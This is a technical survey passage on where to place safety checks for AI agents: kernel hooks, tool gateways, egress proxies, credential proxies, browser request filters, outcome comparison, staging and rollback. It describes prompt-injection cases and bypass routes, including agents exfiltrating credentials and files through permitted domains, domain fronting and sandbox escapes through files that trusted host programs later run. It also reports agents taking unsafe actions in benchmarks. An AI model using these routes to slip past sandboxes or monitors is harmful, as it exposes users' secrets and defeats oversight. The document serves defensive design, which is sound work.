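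The judge used the same model as the agent it was judging, which is a weakness. Zheng and colleagues reviewed 50 randomly chosen decisions, along with those the judge had marked for checking, and agreed with all of them. When the test was repeated with a different model, ActPlane again came first, handling 77.4% of traces correctly, compared with 75.8% in the main test. ActPlane's lead over the tool-level checks seems solid, though the exact percentages are less certain.

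#### Unsafe tasks and missing hooks

The ActPlane evaluation also included 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of harmful requests such as sending out credentials or wiping a system's configuration. The agent behaved unsafely in 106 tasks without ActPlane, and 28 of those remained unsafe with it, a 74% reduction. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it.

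For each task, another agent wrote a policy in advance from the task description. These descriptions included the request for the harmful action, so the policy writer could often see what to forbid. In a prompt injection, the harmful request arrives later in something the agent reads, and a policy written from the user's request might not include a rule against it. The 74% figure is therefore a poor guide to how ActPlane would perform against injection.

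In some of the 28 remaining cases, the harm was in a chat message or in the contents of a file the agent wrote, and ActPlane inspects neither. In others, the agent uploaded a file to a service or changed a database inside the service's own container. The policy had a suitable rule for the intended effect, but ActPlane had no hook on the route the agent used. A check nearer the service would have been better placed to catch these actions.

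Cui and colleagues found more gaps when they tested ActPlane against 19 properties, of which it passed nine. ActPlane had no check when a process sent data, so it missed a connection that the process had opened before reading a secret. When it blocked a process from creating a file, it sometimes left an empty file behind, so even blocking an operation before it runs may not prevent every side effect. Nine out of 19 is not a fair overall score, because the researchers designed the properties for their own competing system, ContractWarden, and ran each test on ActPlane only once. The individual gaps are still worth testing for.

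#### What the checks cost

With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane made replaying an agent's tool actions take 1.9% longer and compiling the Linux kernel take 6.5% longer. With 100 rules, the overhead stayed below 8.4%. No rule matched during these measurements, so they exclude the time needed to handle a violation.

Cui and colleagues measured much larger slowdowns, of 33% to 61% in a virtual machine and 137% to 179% on a physical one. Their test did little except open, read and close files hundreds of thousands of times. These results are compatible with those of Zheng and colleagues, who found that 100 rules raised the time to open a file from 0.58 to 13.4 microseconds. That is a large relative increase, but it is negligible compared with the seconds an agent spends waiting for its model. The overhead matters mainly for builds and tests that access very many small files.

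### Connecting kernel events to the user's request

ActPlane relies on someone to write down in advance what the agent may do, whereas Argus tries to infer this from the user's request. Argus copies the agent's messages to the model just before they are encrypted and picks out the text that the user typed. It confirms this text against the keyboard input or command line recorded in the kernel. Instructions from a web page fail this check, so they cannot grant permissions. A language model then lists the files and network hosts that the request names and what the user wants done with each.

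Most operations inside the project proceed without delay. Argus holds operations that could affect something outside it, such as network connections, changes to files elsewhere and deletions of files that existed before the session. An eBPF program in the kernel cannot wait for a language model's answer, so the LSM hook stops the process and aborts the call before it takes effect. A separate program compares the operation with the user's request and, if necessary, has a small language model judge it. If the operation is approved, the process resumes and the kernel restarts the call. If it is rejected or no answer arrives, Argus kills the process and its children, but the agent keeps running and can try something else.

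Kashyap and colleagues tested Argus with four models on 126 attack scenarios and 43 harmless tasks. They ran each attack five times and counted it as successful if it worked even once.

| Agent's model | Successful attacks without Argus | Successful attacks with Argus | Harmless tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
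| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% |

Argus reduced successful attacks for every model and lowered the share of tasks completed by only 0.7 percentage points on average. It worked best against attacks that started unusual programs or sent credentials out. It was less effective against attacks through web pages, search results and local files, where the defence held in only 20% to 46.7% of scenarios for every model except Claude Opus 4.7, which resisted most attacks on its own. The system calls in these attacks looked like those of ordinary work, so the result depended on the small model's judgement. A check in the kernel is harder to bypass, but ambiguous events are still just as hard to interpret there.

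ContractWarden avoids that judgement by asking a person before the task begins. For each listed file or directory, the person chooses to allow access, deny it, or allow reading but cut off the network afterwards. The agent's process cannot start until the kernel has these choices, so the agent cannot act before the monitor is ready. A restriction on one process then spreads to any process that receives data from it through a file, a pipe or a local socket. ContractWarden passed all 570 runs of its own tests. Its guarantee covers only the listed files, and one wrong choice can leave a secret exposed or stop legitimate work.

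Neither design handles the upload in `release.sh` well. The upload client must read the publishing token and then contact the registry. If ContractWarden cuts off the network after the client reads the token, it stops the release, because it cannot make an exception for one destination. If it allows full access, the script can send the token anywhere. In Argus, if the operator lists the token as sensitive, the small model has to decide whether the upload fits a request that never mentioned the registry. Publishing through a separate server that holds the token avoids the problem.

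## Checking network traffic and calls to remote tools

If a separate server publishes the package, the agent's request has to cross the network, where a check can stop it. One kind of check, a tool gateway, reads MCP messages and can refuse a particular tool call. The other, an egress filter, controls which outside addresses the programs in a sandbox can reach, whether or not they are calling a tool. People often confuse the two, and vendors may call either one a gateway or a proxy, but much of the traffic that passes through one never passes through the other.

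### A tool call at the gateway

Suppose the operator has removed the upload from `release.sh` and offers it as a remote tool named `publish`. The harness's settings contain the gateway's address instead of the tool server's. Posta (2026), in *MCP Guardrails with AARM and Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, describes how agentgateway, an open-source gateway, handles such a call:

1. **The harness sends the request.** Its body names the method, `tools/call`, the tool, `publish`, and the arguments, here a package and a version. The encrypted connection ends at the gateway, which can therefore read all of this.
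2. **The gateway looks up the method.** For each method, the operator chooses whether to check requests, responses, both or neither.
3. **A policy server decides.** This separate program passes the message, rejects it or returns a changed version.
4. **The gateway forwards the call.** The tool server uploads the package.
5. **The result returns through the gateway.** A second check can remove personal data, for example, before the harness receives the result. It can't withdraw a package that is already public.

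If the policy server is unreachable or returns an invalid response, agentgateway rejects the call by default. But it checks only the methods the operator lists. Posta's sample configuration includes tool calls and the replies that list available tools, so a request to read a resource would pass unchecked. A wildcard entry covers every method.

The gateway can't inspect what the tool server does after receiving a call. If that server builds the package from the repository, the gateway receives the version number but not the archive.

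According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts agentgateway, the headers that MCP has required since July 2026 include the tool's name as well as the method. A server can also mark simple arguments for copying into headers. An ordinary web proxy could then apply a rule to the version number without parsing MCP. But the request now contains the same value in both its headers and its body. The Model Context Protocol project requires any server that processes the body to reject a request whose headers don't match it. A gateway that decides from the headers relies on the server to catch any mismatch, so it is safer for the gateway to compare the headers and body itself.

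#### Rules and defaults in Microsoft's toolkit

Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* documents the rules in the company's Agent Governance Toolkit. The software checks the requested tool against a denylist and an allowlist, searches the arguments for dangerous patterns, counts the agent's calls against a limit and, for sensitive tools, asks a person to approve the call. It stops the call at the first failed check or if an unexpected error occurs.

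One of the built-in patterns blocks any text between two backticks, because a shell would run that text as a command. Markdown release notes routinely put command names in backticks, so this pattern would often block calls to a `publish` tool that accepts release notes. An operator can turn off the built-in patterns and write narrower ones.

Although the toolkit blocks an action when an error occurs, it allows every action if no policies are loaded, according to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*. A dashboard may still list the agent as governed. Strict mode instead denies anything that no rule allows. The audit log records attempts, not outcomes, so an "allowed" entry for `publish` doesn't show that the upload succeeded.

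The toolkit can also store a hash of each tool's description and argument schema, and report when either changes. This is useful for remote tools, whose owners can alter them after the operator has approved them. But the hash doesn't cover the server's code, so a tool's behavior can change while its description and schema stay the same.

### Why a gateway alone is optional

A gateway receives only the traffic that programs send to it. The harness is configured to send its tool calls there, but the upload client in the original `release.sh` has its own settings and connects straight to the registry. Any code the agent runs can therefore bypass the gateway, as direct connections did in Toyoda and colleagues' runs.

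Some products called gateways don't receive network traffic. Microsoft's `MCPGateway` is a component that the application calls before it sends a tool call. In Microsoft's .NET example, the developer writes the `if` statement that stops a refused call. This makes it a dispatch check, with the same coverage as any other. The toolkit can also serve as the policy server behind a separate proxy, which is the arrangement Posta describes. A buyer should ask whether traffic has to pass through the product or whether the product checks only the calls that the application submits to it.

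Calls to local tool servers also bypass both remote gateways and egress filters, because the harness sends them to child processes through a pipe instead of the network. If a local server then uploads a package, an egress filter can block that connection only if the server runs inside the filter's boundary.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering post from May 2026, describes Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for general office work that runs code in a virtual machine. Anthropic first ran local MCP servers inside the machine, then moved them onto the user's computer because they were hard to audit, broke when the machine updated and could not reach local programs such as databases. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user installs and lets administrators decide which ones to permit. That seems reasonable for usability, but the virtual machine's network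 rules no longer cover what those servers do.

### Making the network checks compulsory

Under default-deny egress, a sandbox can reach the outside only through a proxy, so a program that ignores its proxy settings can't connect. The rule has to cover more than web traffic. Docker, whose sandboxes run agents in small virtual machines, also blocks raw TCP and UDP connections, which leaves the HTTP proxy as the only way out.

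The operator then adds the tool gateway to the list of permitted addresses and leaves the tool server off it. If both are on the list, code in the sandbox can still call the server directly.

The gateway has to start a local server itself and hold the pipe to it, while the harness connects to the gateway. Microsoft provides a helper that produces a gateway configuration for an existing local server but leaves the original configuration unchanged. The operator must confirm that the harness no longer uses the original, because otherwise the harness can start the server without the gateway. An agent with a shell might also start a second copy of the server program. Keeping the server's credentials outside the sandbox makes that copy much less useful.

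#### Programs outside the boundary

A default-deny rule covers only the programs inside its boundary, and Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. Anthropic notes that the sandbox's list of allowed domains doesn't limit WebFetch, the built-in tool for reading web pages, which follows permission rules instead. The sandbox is off by default. Even when it is turned on, Claude Code runs commands outside it if a required package is missing, unless the operator has set `failIfUnavailable`.

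An operator whose release upload fails in the sandbox might add `./release.sh *` to `excludedCommands`. The script, and any command the agent added to it, would then run with the user's full access and no network proxy.

An ordinary permission rule that allows the script can have the same effect, because Claude may retry a command outside the sandbox after it fails inside, and a matching allow rule approves the retry without a prompt. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false turns these retries off. Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process in a container or virtual machine to put file tools, hooks and local servers behind the same boundary as shell commands.

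### What an egress filter can read

Now suppose that `release.sh` still contains the upload and runs inside the sandbox. The upload client's request goes through these steps:

1. The client asks the proxy to open a connection to the registry's host name on port 443.
2. The proxy compares the name with its list and refuses the connection or opens it.
3. The client and the registry set up TLS, the encryption used by HTTPS, through that connection.
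4. The proxy passes the encrypted data along. It can record the address, the time and the number of bytes in each direction.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's built-in proxy allows or blocks each request based on the requested host name, without decrypting the traffic. The client supplies that name, so on some shared hosting networks it can give the proxy one site's name and put another's in the encrypted request, a technique known as domain fronting. An operator can detect this by decrypting the traffic and comparing the two names, or reduce the risk by keeping broad shared domains off the allowlist.

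A decrypting proxy replaces the single encrypted connection with two. It presents the client with its own certificate for the registry's name, which the client accepts because the operator has installed the proxy's certificate authority in the sandbox. The proxy can then read the request, apply a rule and re-encrypt it for the registry. Because the proxy handles every password and token in readable form, it needs at least as much protection as the credentials.

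A proxy can use a request's HTTP method to help distinguish uploads from downloads. *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (2026) describes a limited mode in OpenAI's coding agent that permits only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the methods normally used for reading. With this rule, the agent could install packages from a registry but not publish to it through the usual methods. According to the article, the proxy must decrypt HTTPS traffic to see the method. The rule also doesn't stop every leak, since a GET request can carry data in its URL.

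The same upload looks quite different at each placement:

| Placement | What the check can read | What it could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Tool gateway, upload inside `release.sh` | Nothing | Nothing |
| Tool gateway, upload through the `publish` tool | The tool's name, the package and the version | Whether this version may go out |
| Egress filter without decryption | The registry's host name, the time and the number of bytes sent | Whether the sandbox may contact the registry at all |
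| Egress filter with decryption | The HTTP method, the address, the headers and the archive | Whether this is an upload, and to which package |

The byte count is weak evidence. Sending 40 megabytes to a registry suggests an upload, but most of the archive has left by the time the filter has counted the bytes. A size limit could stop a large transfer partway through, but it would not stop a small file of secrets from getting out.

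### Data sent to a permitted address

An address rule works well when the destination is wrong. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher persuaded an employee to run a prompt that told Claude Code to read cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude completed the transfer in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the employee had entered the instructions, Anthropic's safeguards in the model had nothing unusual to detect. The post describing the exercise concludes that egress controls and limits on file access are the only dependable defence here. A default-deny filter would have blocked the connection to the unfamiliar server, whatever Claude's reason for making it.

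In another case, Cowork's egress proxy permitted a legitimate domain, Anthropic's API, because Cowork has to reach it. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and an attacker's API key. Claude read other files in the folder and used that key to upload them to Anthropic's file service. The proxy checked the destination and allowed the connection, and the files arrived in the attacker's account.

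Anthropic now regards an allowlist entry as a "capability grant". Permitting a domain permits every function the service offers there, including uploads to other people's accounts. The same problem can arise with a package registry, which many coding sandboxes permit so that the agent can install dependencies. If the registry accepts uploads at the same address, the agent can upload private code as a new package under someone else's account.

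Anthropic fixed the fault with a decrypting proxy that accepts API requests only if they contain the session token issued to that virtual machine. The proxy also blocks headers that would make the API fetch data from another server. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because Cowork requests reaching its servers look like any other client's. That explains why the check could not run on the servers, but not why it had to run inside the virtual machine instead of on the user's computer, where it would be harder for code in the sandbox to alter.

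The proxy applied its rule correctly, but the rule was too broad. A well-tested proxy with the same list would also have let the files through. The post nevertheless presents the incident as evidence that custom components fail more often than established ones.

A rule about accounts and methods still doesn't test whether the content should be sent. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read a database and post to Slack. It can copy a customer list into a public channel using only permitted actions. There is little research on controlling outgoing content at the network; Rashidi found only one paper on egress control among the 39 he surveyed. That paper proposes limiting the detail in outgoing messages to what the task requires, and reports far fewer successful attacks in simulations. Such a rule needs information about the task, which an ordinary egress filter doesn't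 have.

### Keeping credentials at the proxy

The publishing token can stay at the proxy instead of on a separate tool server. Either way, the registry rejects an upload sent to it directly, because the request contains no token.

deer's *Network & Auth Proxy*, the documentation of a small open-source sandbox for Claude Code, describes this design. Programs in the sandbox send requests without real credentials. A proxy on the host intercepts requests to certain domains and adds the authentication headers before forwarding them, so the credentials never enter the sandbox.

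Claude Code's `mask` setting can do something similar. Jiangren's *Claude Code Sandboxing* explains that it gives a command a stand-in value, which the proxy replaces with the real credential. By default, though, sandboxed commands inherit the tokens in the user's environment and can read common credential files. If the registry token is in an environment variable, `release.sh` and everything it starts can read it until the operator changes that default.

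Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the computer's keychain. Its virtual machine receives only a session token with narrower permissions, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's own login. Code in the sandbox might still steal that token, but the token would give an attacker less access than the user's credentials would, and for a shorter time.

A proxy that holds a credential must also check which requests may use it. If the proxy adds the publishing token to every request for the registry, any program in the sandbox can publish whatever the token allows, without reading the token. The proxy should add the token only to requests that a rule permits, such as an upload of one named package, and the token itself should allow nothing else. The proxy should also reject or replace any credential already in the request. Otherwise someone can supply their own, as the attacker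 did in the Cowork case.

Having a proxy add credentials to requests also helps with old permissions. Microsoft warns that its toolkit neither tracks nor revokes the credentials an agent has collected, so an email token from one task may still work during the next. Microsoft recommends short-lived credentials. With a proxy, the operator can also stop adding the email token as soon as the first task ends, without finding every copy the agent may have made.

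### Browser agents

For an agent that uses a web browser, the network is often a better place for a check than the tool call. The agent's tools click, type and scroll, and a click at a given position might open an email or delete it, depending on the page. In *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025), an agent blocked from navigating directly to a site still reached it by searching for it and clicking the result.

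CELLMATE checks the HTTP requests that result from an agent's clicks. A POST request to GitLab's SSH key page, for example, means "add an SSH key" no matter which button produced it. CELLMATE needs a list, called an agent sitemap, that translates requests into actions. Each entry contains a method, an address pattern and an action name such as `PlaceOrder`. It can also specify where to find a value that the policy needs.

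For an instruction to buy a coffee maker for at most $50, the check works as follows:

1. A language model reads the user's request and selects the smallest sufficient set of policies from a prepared list. It receives no web pages at this stage, so text on a page can't influence the choice.
2. The user confirms the policies and the $50 limit, which then stay fixed for the task.
3. The agent fills the cart and clicks the order button.
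4. A browser extension intercepts the resulting request, recognises it as `PlaceOrder` and compares the cart total with the limit. On Amazon, the total appears only on the page and not in the request, so the extension has to read it there.
5. The extension allows the request or blocks it.

A limit on each order would still permit two orders of $49, so CELLMATE can also count matching requests and allow just one.

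The models selected the right policies for at least 94% of tasks in each category of website. They did less well when they also had to extract limits for shopping tasks, getting 26 to 31 of 32 right. Users are meant to catch such errors when asked to confirm, but they may not catch many. Anthropic found that people approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and paid less attention as the prompts accumulated. However, people may read a single prompt at the start of a task more closely.

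To test enforcement, the researchers assumed that an attacker already had full control of the agent. They wrote scripts for 12 harmful goals on GitLab, such as deleting a project or stealing an access token, and ran them under policies that allowed only reading and writing issues. CELLMATE blocked all 12. Every goal required an action the policies forbade, so the test shows that the blocking works but doesn't measure what share of real attacks it would stop. An agent with permission to comment on issues could still paste private text into a public comment, the same problem Anthropic had with its permitted domain.

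The extension added 7.25% to page-loading times with 100 sitemap entries and 15% with 300, which is small compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model. Coverage is a larger concern. CELLMATE doesn't inspect WebSockets, the long-lived connections that many sites use for live updates, and it relies on other browser extensions not interfering with requests. An action missing from the sitemap gets no added protection. Meng and colleagues wrote 51 entries for GitLab by hand and hope that websites will publish their own. They expect sites to be slow to offer their functions through MCP, and sites may well be slow to publish sitemaps too. But a company can write its own sitemaps for the few sites its agents use.

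## Side effects that appear later or in another system

A check can parse a call correctly and apply the right rule but still miss the call's effects, because they occur after the call returns or inside a program that the check doesn't cover. For example, when `release.sh` ends, the nightly job it schedules is only an entry in the scheduler's records. The job runs hours later, perhaps after the user has closed the agent.

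The list by Toyoda and colleagues includes two delayed paths: a background process and a job in the host's scheduler. The background process is easier to deal with because shutting down the agent's container ends it, while the scheduled job survives the shutdown.

### Files that a trusted program runs later

A coding agent's sandbox usually lets the agent write inside the project folder and protects the rest of the machine. But editors, build tools and version control take instructions from files in that folder, and they often run outside the sandbox with the user's permissions. If the agent edits `release.sh` and the user runs it the next day from an ordinary terminal, the edited script runs outside the sandbox.

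In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, written for the firm Pillar Security, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (July 2026) reported that agents in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity could cross their sandbox boundaries. In almost every case, a trusted program outside the sandbox later acted on something the agent had written. Pillar lists the findings in Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI as fixed, and OpenAI paid a bounty for one of them. Google accepted two reports about Antigravity as valid but lowered their severity because an attack would require the user to trust a repository containing hidden instructions. Google did not patch them, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. Google's reasoning seems lenient, since developers routinely open other people's repositories.

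The remedy is to treat every file the agent writes as untrusted wherever another program later reads it. Cohen and colleagues recommend recording which files came from the agent and requiring explicit approval when it creates or changes anything that triggers automation on the host. Where possible, the program that acts on such a file should run under the same restrictions as the agent. They also advise cutting off the agent's access to privileged local services it doesn't need, because those services can do things for it that the sandbox blocks.

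### Work handed to another agent or service

Suppose the coding agent asks a separate release agent on a company server to publish version 2.4.1. A check on the coding agent can read the request, but the release agent has its own harness, tools and credentials, and may take twenty steps to carry it out. An ordinary service can also trigger further actions. A company's build service might start a deployment whenever someone pushes a commit, so an agent with permission to push could also deploy.

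The second agent may also have more authority than the first. Two systems in Rashidi's survey address this. SEAgent treats the problem as a confused deputy, a security fault in which a program with broad permissions misuses them for someone who lacks them. It tracks exchanges between agents and tools as a graph and applies access rules to those exchanges. PORTICO handles leftover permissions by issuing time-limited tokens and revoking them when the subtask finishes. For the release, the server should check whether the original user may publish this package, and its agent's permission to publish should expire with the request.

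### Changes inside a remote database

The hardest consequences to observe are those inside a system that the operator's hooks don't reach. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that changes invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". A hook can read and approve the update, but the database has a trigger (a stored rule that runs when a table changes) that inserts a notification nobody approved. The database reports success, and reading the invoice back confirms the new status but doesn't reveal the notification.

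Reading the call more carefully can't solve this. The researchers built 38 pairs of tasks that were identical in everything available before execution, but one task in each pair had a hidden extra effect. An approver with only that information has to give both tasks in a pair the same answer, so if it lets through *x* of the clean tasks, it can stop at most 38 − *x* of the hidden effects. A language model acting as approver allowed eight of the 38 requests and withheld the other 30, so it let through eight clean tasks and stopped 30 hidden effects. A check that compared the results after execution got all 38 pairs right.

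### Comparing the result with an approved result

Zhang and colleagues turned this into a system called EffectMatch, which they published in September 2026. The application writes down the permitted changes before the agent acts, and EffectMatch compares them with the changes that occur. For the invoice, it works as follows:

1. The application records the approved outcome *A*, here one change of status on one invoice. The agent can't write *A* itself, since it would then be approving its own work.
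2. EffectMatch ties the approval to the current data and to a single execution.
3. It confirms that it can either observe or block every route by which the operation could leave a lasting change. If it finds a route it can't classify, it refuses to start.
4. It runs the update in a database transaction and holds the transaction open. Recording triggers on the registered tables log every write, including writes that other triggers make.
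5. It builds the observed outcome *E* from these records and compares it with *A*.
6. It commits the transaction or rolls it back, then saves the decision for any later step that depends on it.

Both *A* and *E* are multisets, lists in which order doesn't matter but repeats do, so one notification differs from two. The comparison has three possible results:

- **Exact:** the record of *E* is complete and *E* = *A*.
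- **Diverged:** the record is complete and *E* ≠ *A*.
- **Indeterminate:** EffectMatch can't establish that the record is complete.

The invoice update diverges, because *E* contains *A* plus a notification. The database then discards both writes.

EffectMatch works best when the system can hold a change before making it permanent, as databases and draft-and-publish interfaces can. For other remote services, it can only restrict the request, read the result afterwards and stop later steps if the result is wrong. In a test on GitHub, it detected an altered issue title in all 40 trials and blocked the next step, but the altered title remained.

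#### Results and the cost of writing the answer first

The researchers ran tasks both correctly and with deliberate faults, such as a missing, duplicated or altered write. They compared EffectMatch with AgentSpec, which applies rules to the call, and with a simpler workflow that discards the result whenever a tool reports an error.

| Tasks | Other check | Wrong results the other check committed | Wrong results EffectMatch committed | Correct runs EffectMatch committed |
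|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 database tasks | AgentSpec | 27 of 27 | 0 of 27 | 9 of 9 |
| 12 business tasks | Discard on error | 117 of 117 | 0 of 117 | 36 of 36 |
| 206 business tasks | Discard on error | 276 of 492 | 0 of 492 | 618 of 618 |

AgentSpec rejected all nine unapproved writes that were visible in the call. It failed on the other 27 because the command text stayed the same and the fault arose inside the database. The error-based workflow also discarded 21 correct results on the 206 tasks, since an agent can recover from an error.

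The zeros are not very surprising, since EffectMatch was bound to detect a mismatch when it had the right answer in advance and a full view of the data. For the 206 tasks, the approved outcome was a saved copy of an earlier correct run. The tests do show that checks on calls and error codes miss these faults, and that comparing outcomes need not block correct work. In 54 live runs with three agent setups, EffectMatch saved the correct result in 51. The other three succeeded on a rerun, after the researchers fixed how the software finished a run.

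The main difficulty is writing *A*. For the 15 tasks with independent approvals, the researchers wrote specifications by hand and calculated the expected data separately. In one task, a customer cancels the unshipped part of an order, and the specification has to select the phone case, leave the delivered phone alone and set a refund of 35 to the original payment method. This is almost programming the task a second time. It may be worth the effort for refunds or payments, which follow fixed rules and recur thousands of times, but nobody can write down in advance the exact code changes that a bug fix will need.

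For a release, a coarser version is practical. The operator could approve one new commit, one new public version of one package and no other change, without specifying the commit's contents. If the comparison includes the scheduler's records, it would then show the nightly job as a difference.

The speed seems acceptable. EffectMatch added a median of about 1 millisecond to local business tasks, and in PostgreSQL, confirming that every route was covered raised the time for a small operation from 13 to 29 milliseconds. The locks may slow a busy database more, because EffectMatch holds them on all the registered tables until it commits or rolls back. EffectMatch can also cause delays when the result is correct. In 90 test runs, the process stopped after saving a correct result but before recording the decision, and each time EffectMatch blocked the follow-up work until someone could reconcile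 the two.

### Staging changes and rolling them back

When nobody can specify the result in advance, the operator can review the agent's changes before they become final. Zhong, Liao and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem for this purpose, after studying 290 public reports of agents misusing files (*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 2026). Of the reports that recorded whether the user could recover, 40% described permanent loss.

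YoloFS sits between the agent and the real files. It stores each change separately, shows the agent the changed version and takes a snapshot after every command. The agent receives a list of what the command changed and can return to an earlier snapshot. Only the user can commit the changes to the real files. This also helps with the Pillar problem, because an outside program keeps reading the old files until the user commits.

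The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command also did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that deleted documentation. Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three it accepted the changes as part of the job, including one where a deployment script deleted the source folder after copying it. The real files were still intact in all 11 cases, but the user would have had to notice any remaining damage during review. A deletion was easy to notice in these projects, which had at most 41 lines of code, but review of a large change would probably catch less.

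*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that runs each command in a container with the network disabled and records the files the command changes, the secrets it reads and the connections it attempts. A separate language model judges the command by comparing a short report of these effects with the user's request. Caper then keeps the new state or restores the earlier snapshot and tells the agent why.

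An extended set of YoloFS tasks has 102 dangerous tasks, each paired with a safe version that uses the same request and command but a harmless tool. Inside Claude Code, replacing the auto mode classifier with Caper cut the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm from 62.7% to 6.9%. On SABER, a broader benchmark, the reduction was smaller, from 14.8% to 10.0%.

In Caper's own harness, the same approver blocked 61.8% of the safe twins when it saw only the conversation, and adding a model's prediction of the command's effects didn't change that figure. Showing it the observed effects reduced the figure to 1.0%. However, Wu and colleagues didn't test tools that behave differently in a sandbox or delay their harm. A report on one run would show that a scheduled job now exists, but not what the job will do.

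#### When a rollback is incomplete

*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a simpler design that copies the project before a risky command and restores the copy if the command reports failure. It does not undo the changes if a command does harm but reports success. In a small test, the design increased package installation time from 4.69 to 6.51 seconds.

A failed release could also be only partly undone. Suppose the upload succeeds, but the script then fails to create the nightly job and exits with an error. The sandbox restores the files to their state before the release, which removes the commit. Version 2.4.1 stays public, but the repository no longer contains the commit it came from.

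Restoring only the files can cause problems even within one machine. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that running processes keep their own memory and open files, so they no longer match the restored project. A development server might keep serving code that the rollback removed. A complete rollback has to restore the files and the processes together.

### Effects that nobody can undo

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) calls a side effect irreversible if the software running the agent can't restore the earlier state on its own. Sending an email, posting to a public channel and deleting a file from someone else's server all meet this definition. Reading a secret can't be undone either, so YoloFS asks the user before it allows access to sensitive files.

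One option is to delay the irreversible step. *Cordon* (2026) holds external actions in an outbox until the software has validated the whole task. If validation fails, the software cancels any actions still waiting. Each entry also carries a key that prevents the action from being sent twice if the software crashes and restarts. The outbox can't undo an action after sending it, so *Parallax* (2026) recommends human approval for irreversible external actions.

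The upload in `release.sh` doesn't fit this pattern. It would fail in Caper's container, which has no network, and approving the command afterwards would keep the failed result because Caper runs each command only once. Wu and colleagues suggest a proxy that records requests and returns placeholder answers, but the script could then print that version 2.4.1 is public when nobody has received it. The upload has to become a separate action that the outbox can hold while the script does everything else.

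Another possibility is compensation, a second action that counteracts the first. Yan's example is shutting down a cloud server that the agent should not have started. That limits the bill, but sending a correction after a mistaken email does not remove the first email from the recipient's inbox. Zhang and colleagues require new approval for any compensating action, which is sensible because the second action can also do damage.

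### The nightly job at each placement

A check has two chances to catch the scheduled job, once when `release.sh` creates it and again each time it runs.

| Placement | When the script creates the job | When the job runs |
|---|---|---|
| Model output or dispatch | Receives only the script's name and the version | Receives nothing, because there is no tool call |
| Tool gateway | Receives nothing | Receives nothing, unless the job calls a tool through it |
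| Egress filter | Receives nothing | Can block the connection if the job runs inside its boundary |
| Kernel | Can refuse to start the scheduling program or to let it write the entry | Needs a hook that also covers programs the scheduler starts |
| Staged files | Can hold the entry until the user commits | Has no further control |
| Outcome comparison | Can report an unapproved job, if it covers the scheduler's records | Needs a separate approval for the new run |

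The staged-files row applies only if the scheduling program writes its entry directly to a file. If the program instead sends a request to a service outside YoloFS to add the job, the service writes to the real filesystem and the entry takes effect immediately.

Tracking the job in the kernel is also awkward. ActPlane's labels spread through files, so in principle the scheduler would acquire the agent's label when it read an entry the agent had written. But every job the scheduler started afterwards would then carry the label, including the user's own backups.

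The job is therefore much easier to stop when the script creates it. The operator can run the agent in a container with no access to the host's scheduler and delete the container after the session, which removes any job created inside it. If the team wants a nightly check, the operator can give the agent a tool that schedules one fixed program, stored where the agent can't edit it. That program only needs to read a public page and report the result, so it can run under its own account without the publishing token.

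## When the state changes between the check and the action

Suppose the agent runs the tests on the main branch, sees them pass and asks the user to approve `./release.sh 2.4.1`. Before the user approves, a colleague merges a change to the same branch, so the script publishes untested code. The agent's check was correct when it ran, and the shell executed the command the user approved, but the repository had changed between the check and the execution.

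This is a TOCTOU fault in external state, meaning files, databases, web pages and anything else that other people and programs can change. It is the same kind of race that Watson found in system-call arguments, except that minutes can pass between the check and the agent's action.

### The race over a file name

The classic case is a Unix program that runs with administrator rights but saves a file for an ordinary user. The program makes one system call to check whether that user may write to a path, then another to open the path. *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) explains why this is unsafe. The kernel looks up the path again on each call, so if someone replaces the file between the two calls, the program opens a file whose permissions it never checked. Several versions of xterm, a terminal program, had this fault.

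An attacker can exploit the fault only if the program relies on an earlier check and someone untrusted can change what the path refers to before the program uses it. An untrusted user who can write to even one directory on the path can make that change. If the program reads the file instead of overwriting it, the file's contents must be trustworthy too. A file descriptor avoids the path problem because it refers to the file itself, and another process cannot redirect it.

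More checks might seem to be the answer, but Dean and Hu (2004), in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, proved that they cannot reliably close the gap on existing Unix systems. Their proof makes three assumptions:

- The program can check the user's permission only through the path.
- No single call both checks the permission and returns a fixed reference to the file.
- The attacker can act between any two of the program's calls.

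The attacker then puts a permitted file in place just before each permission check and the forbidden file just after it. Every check examines the permitted file and every other call reaches the same forbidden file, so the program has no inconsistency to detect.

Dean and Hu note that the argument extends to anything a program cannot check and acquire in one operation. Many agent tools fit that description. A bank's tool server might offer one tool that reads a balance and another that sends money, with no tool that does both.

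### Why agents leave a longer interval

A file race happens in the gap between two system calls, which may be on adjacent lines of code. The gap is usually longer when an agent reads something and then acts on it, because the harness has to send the result to the model, wait for a reply, parse it and run any hooks. Rate limits and busy queues can add to the delay. If the call needs approval, it also waits for a person.

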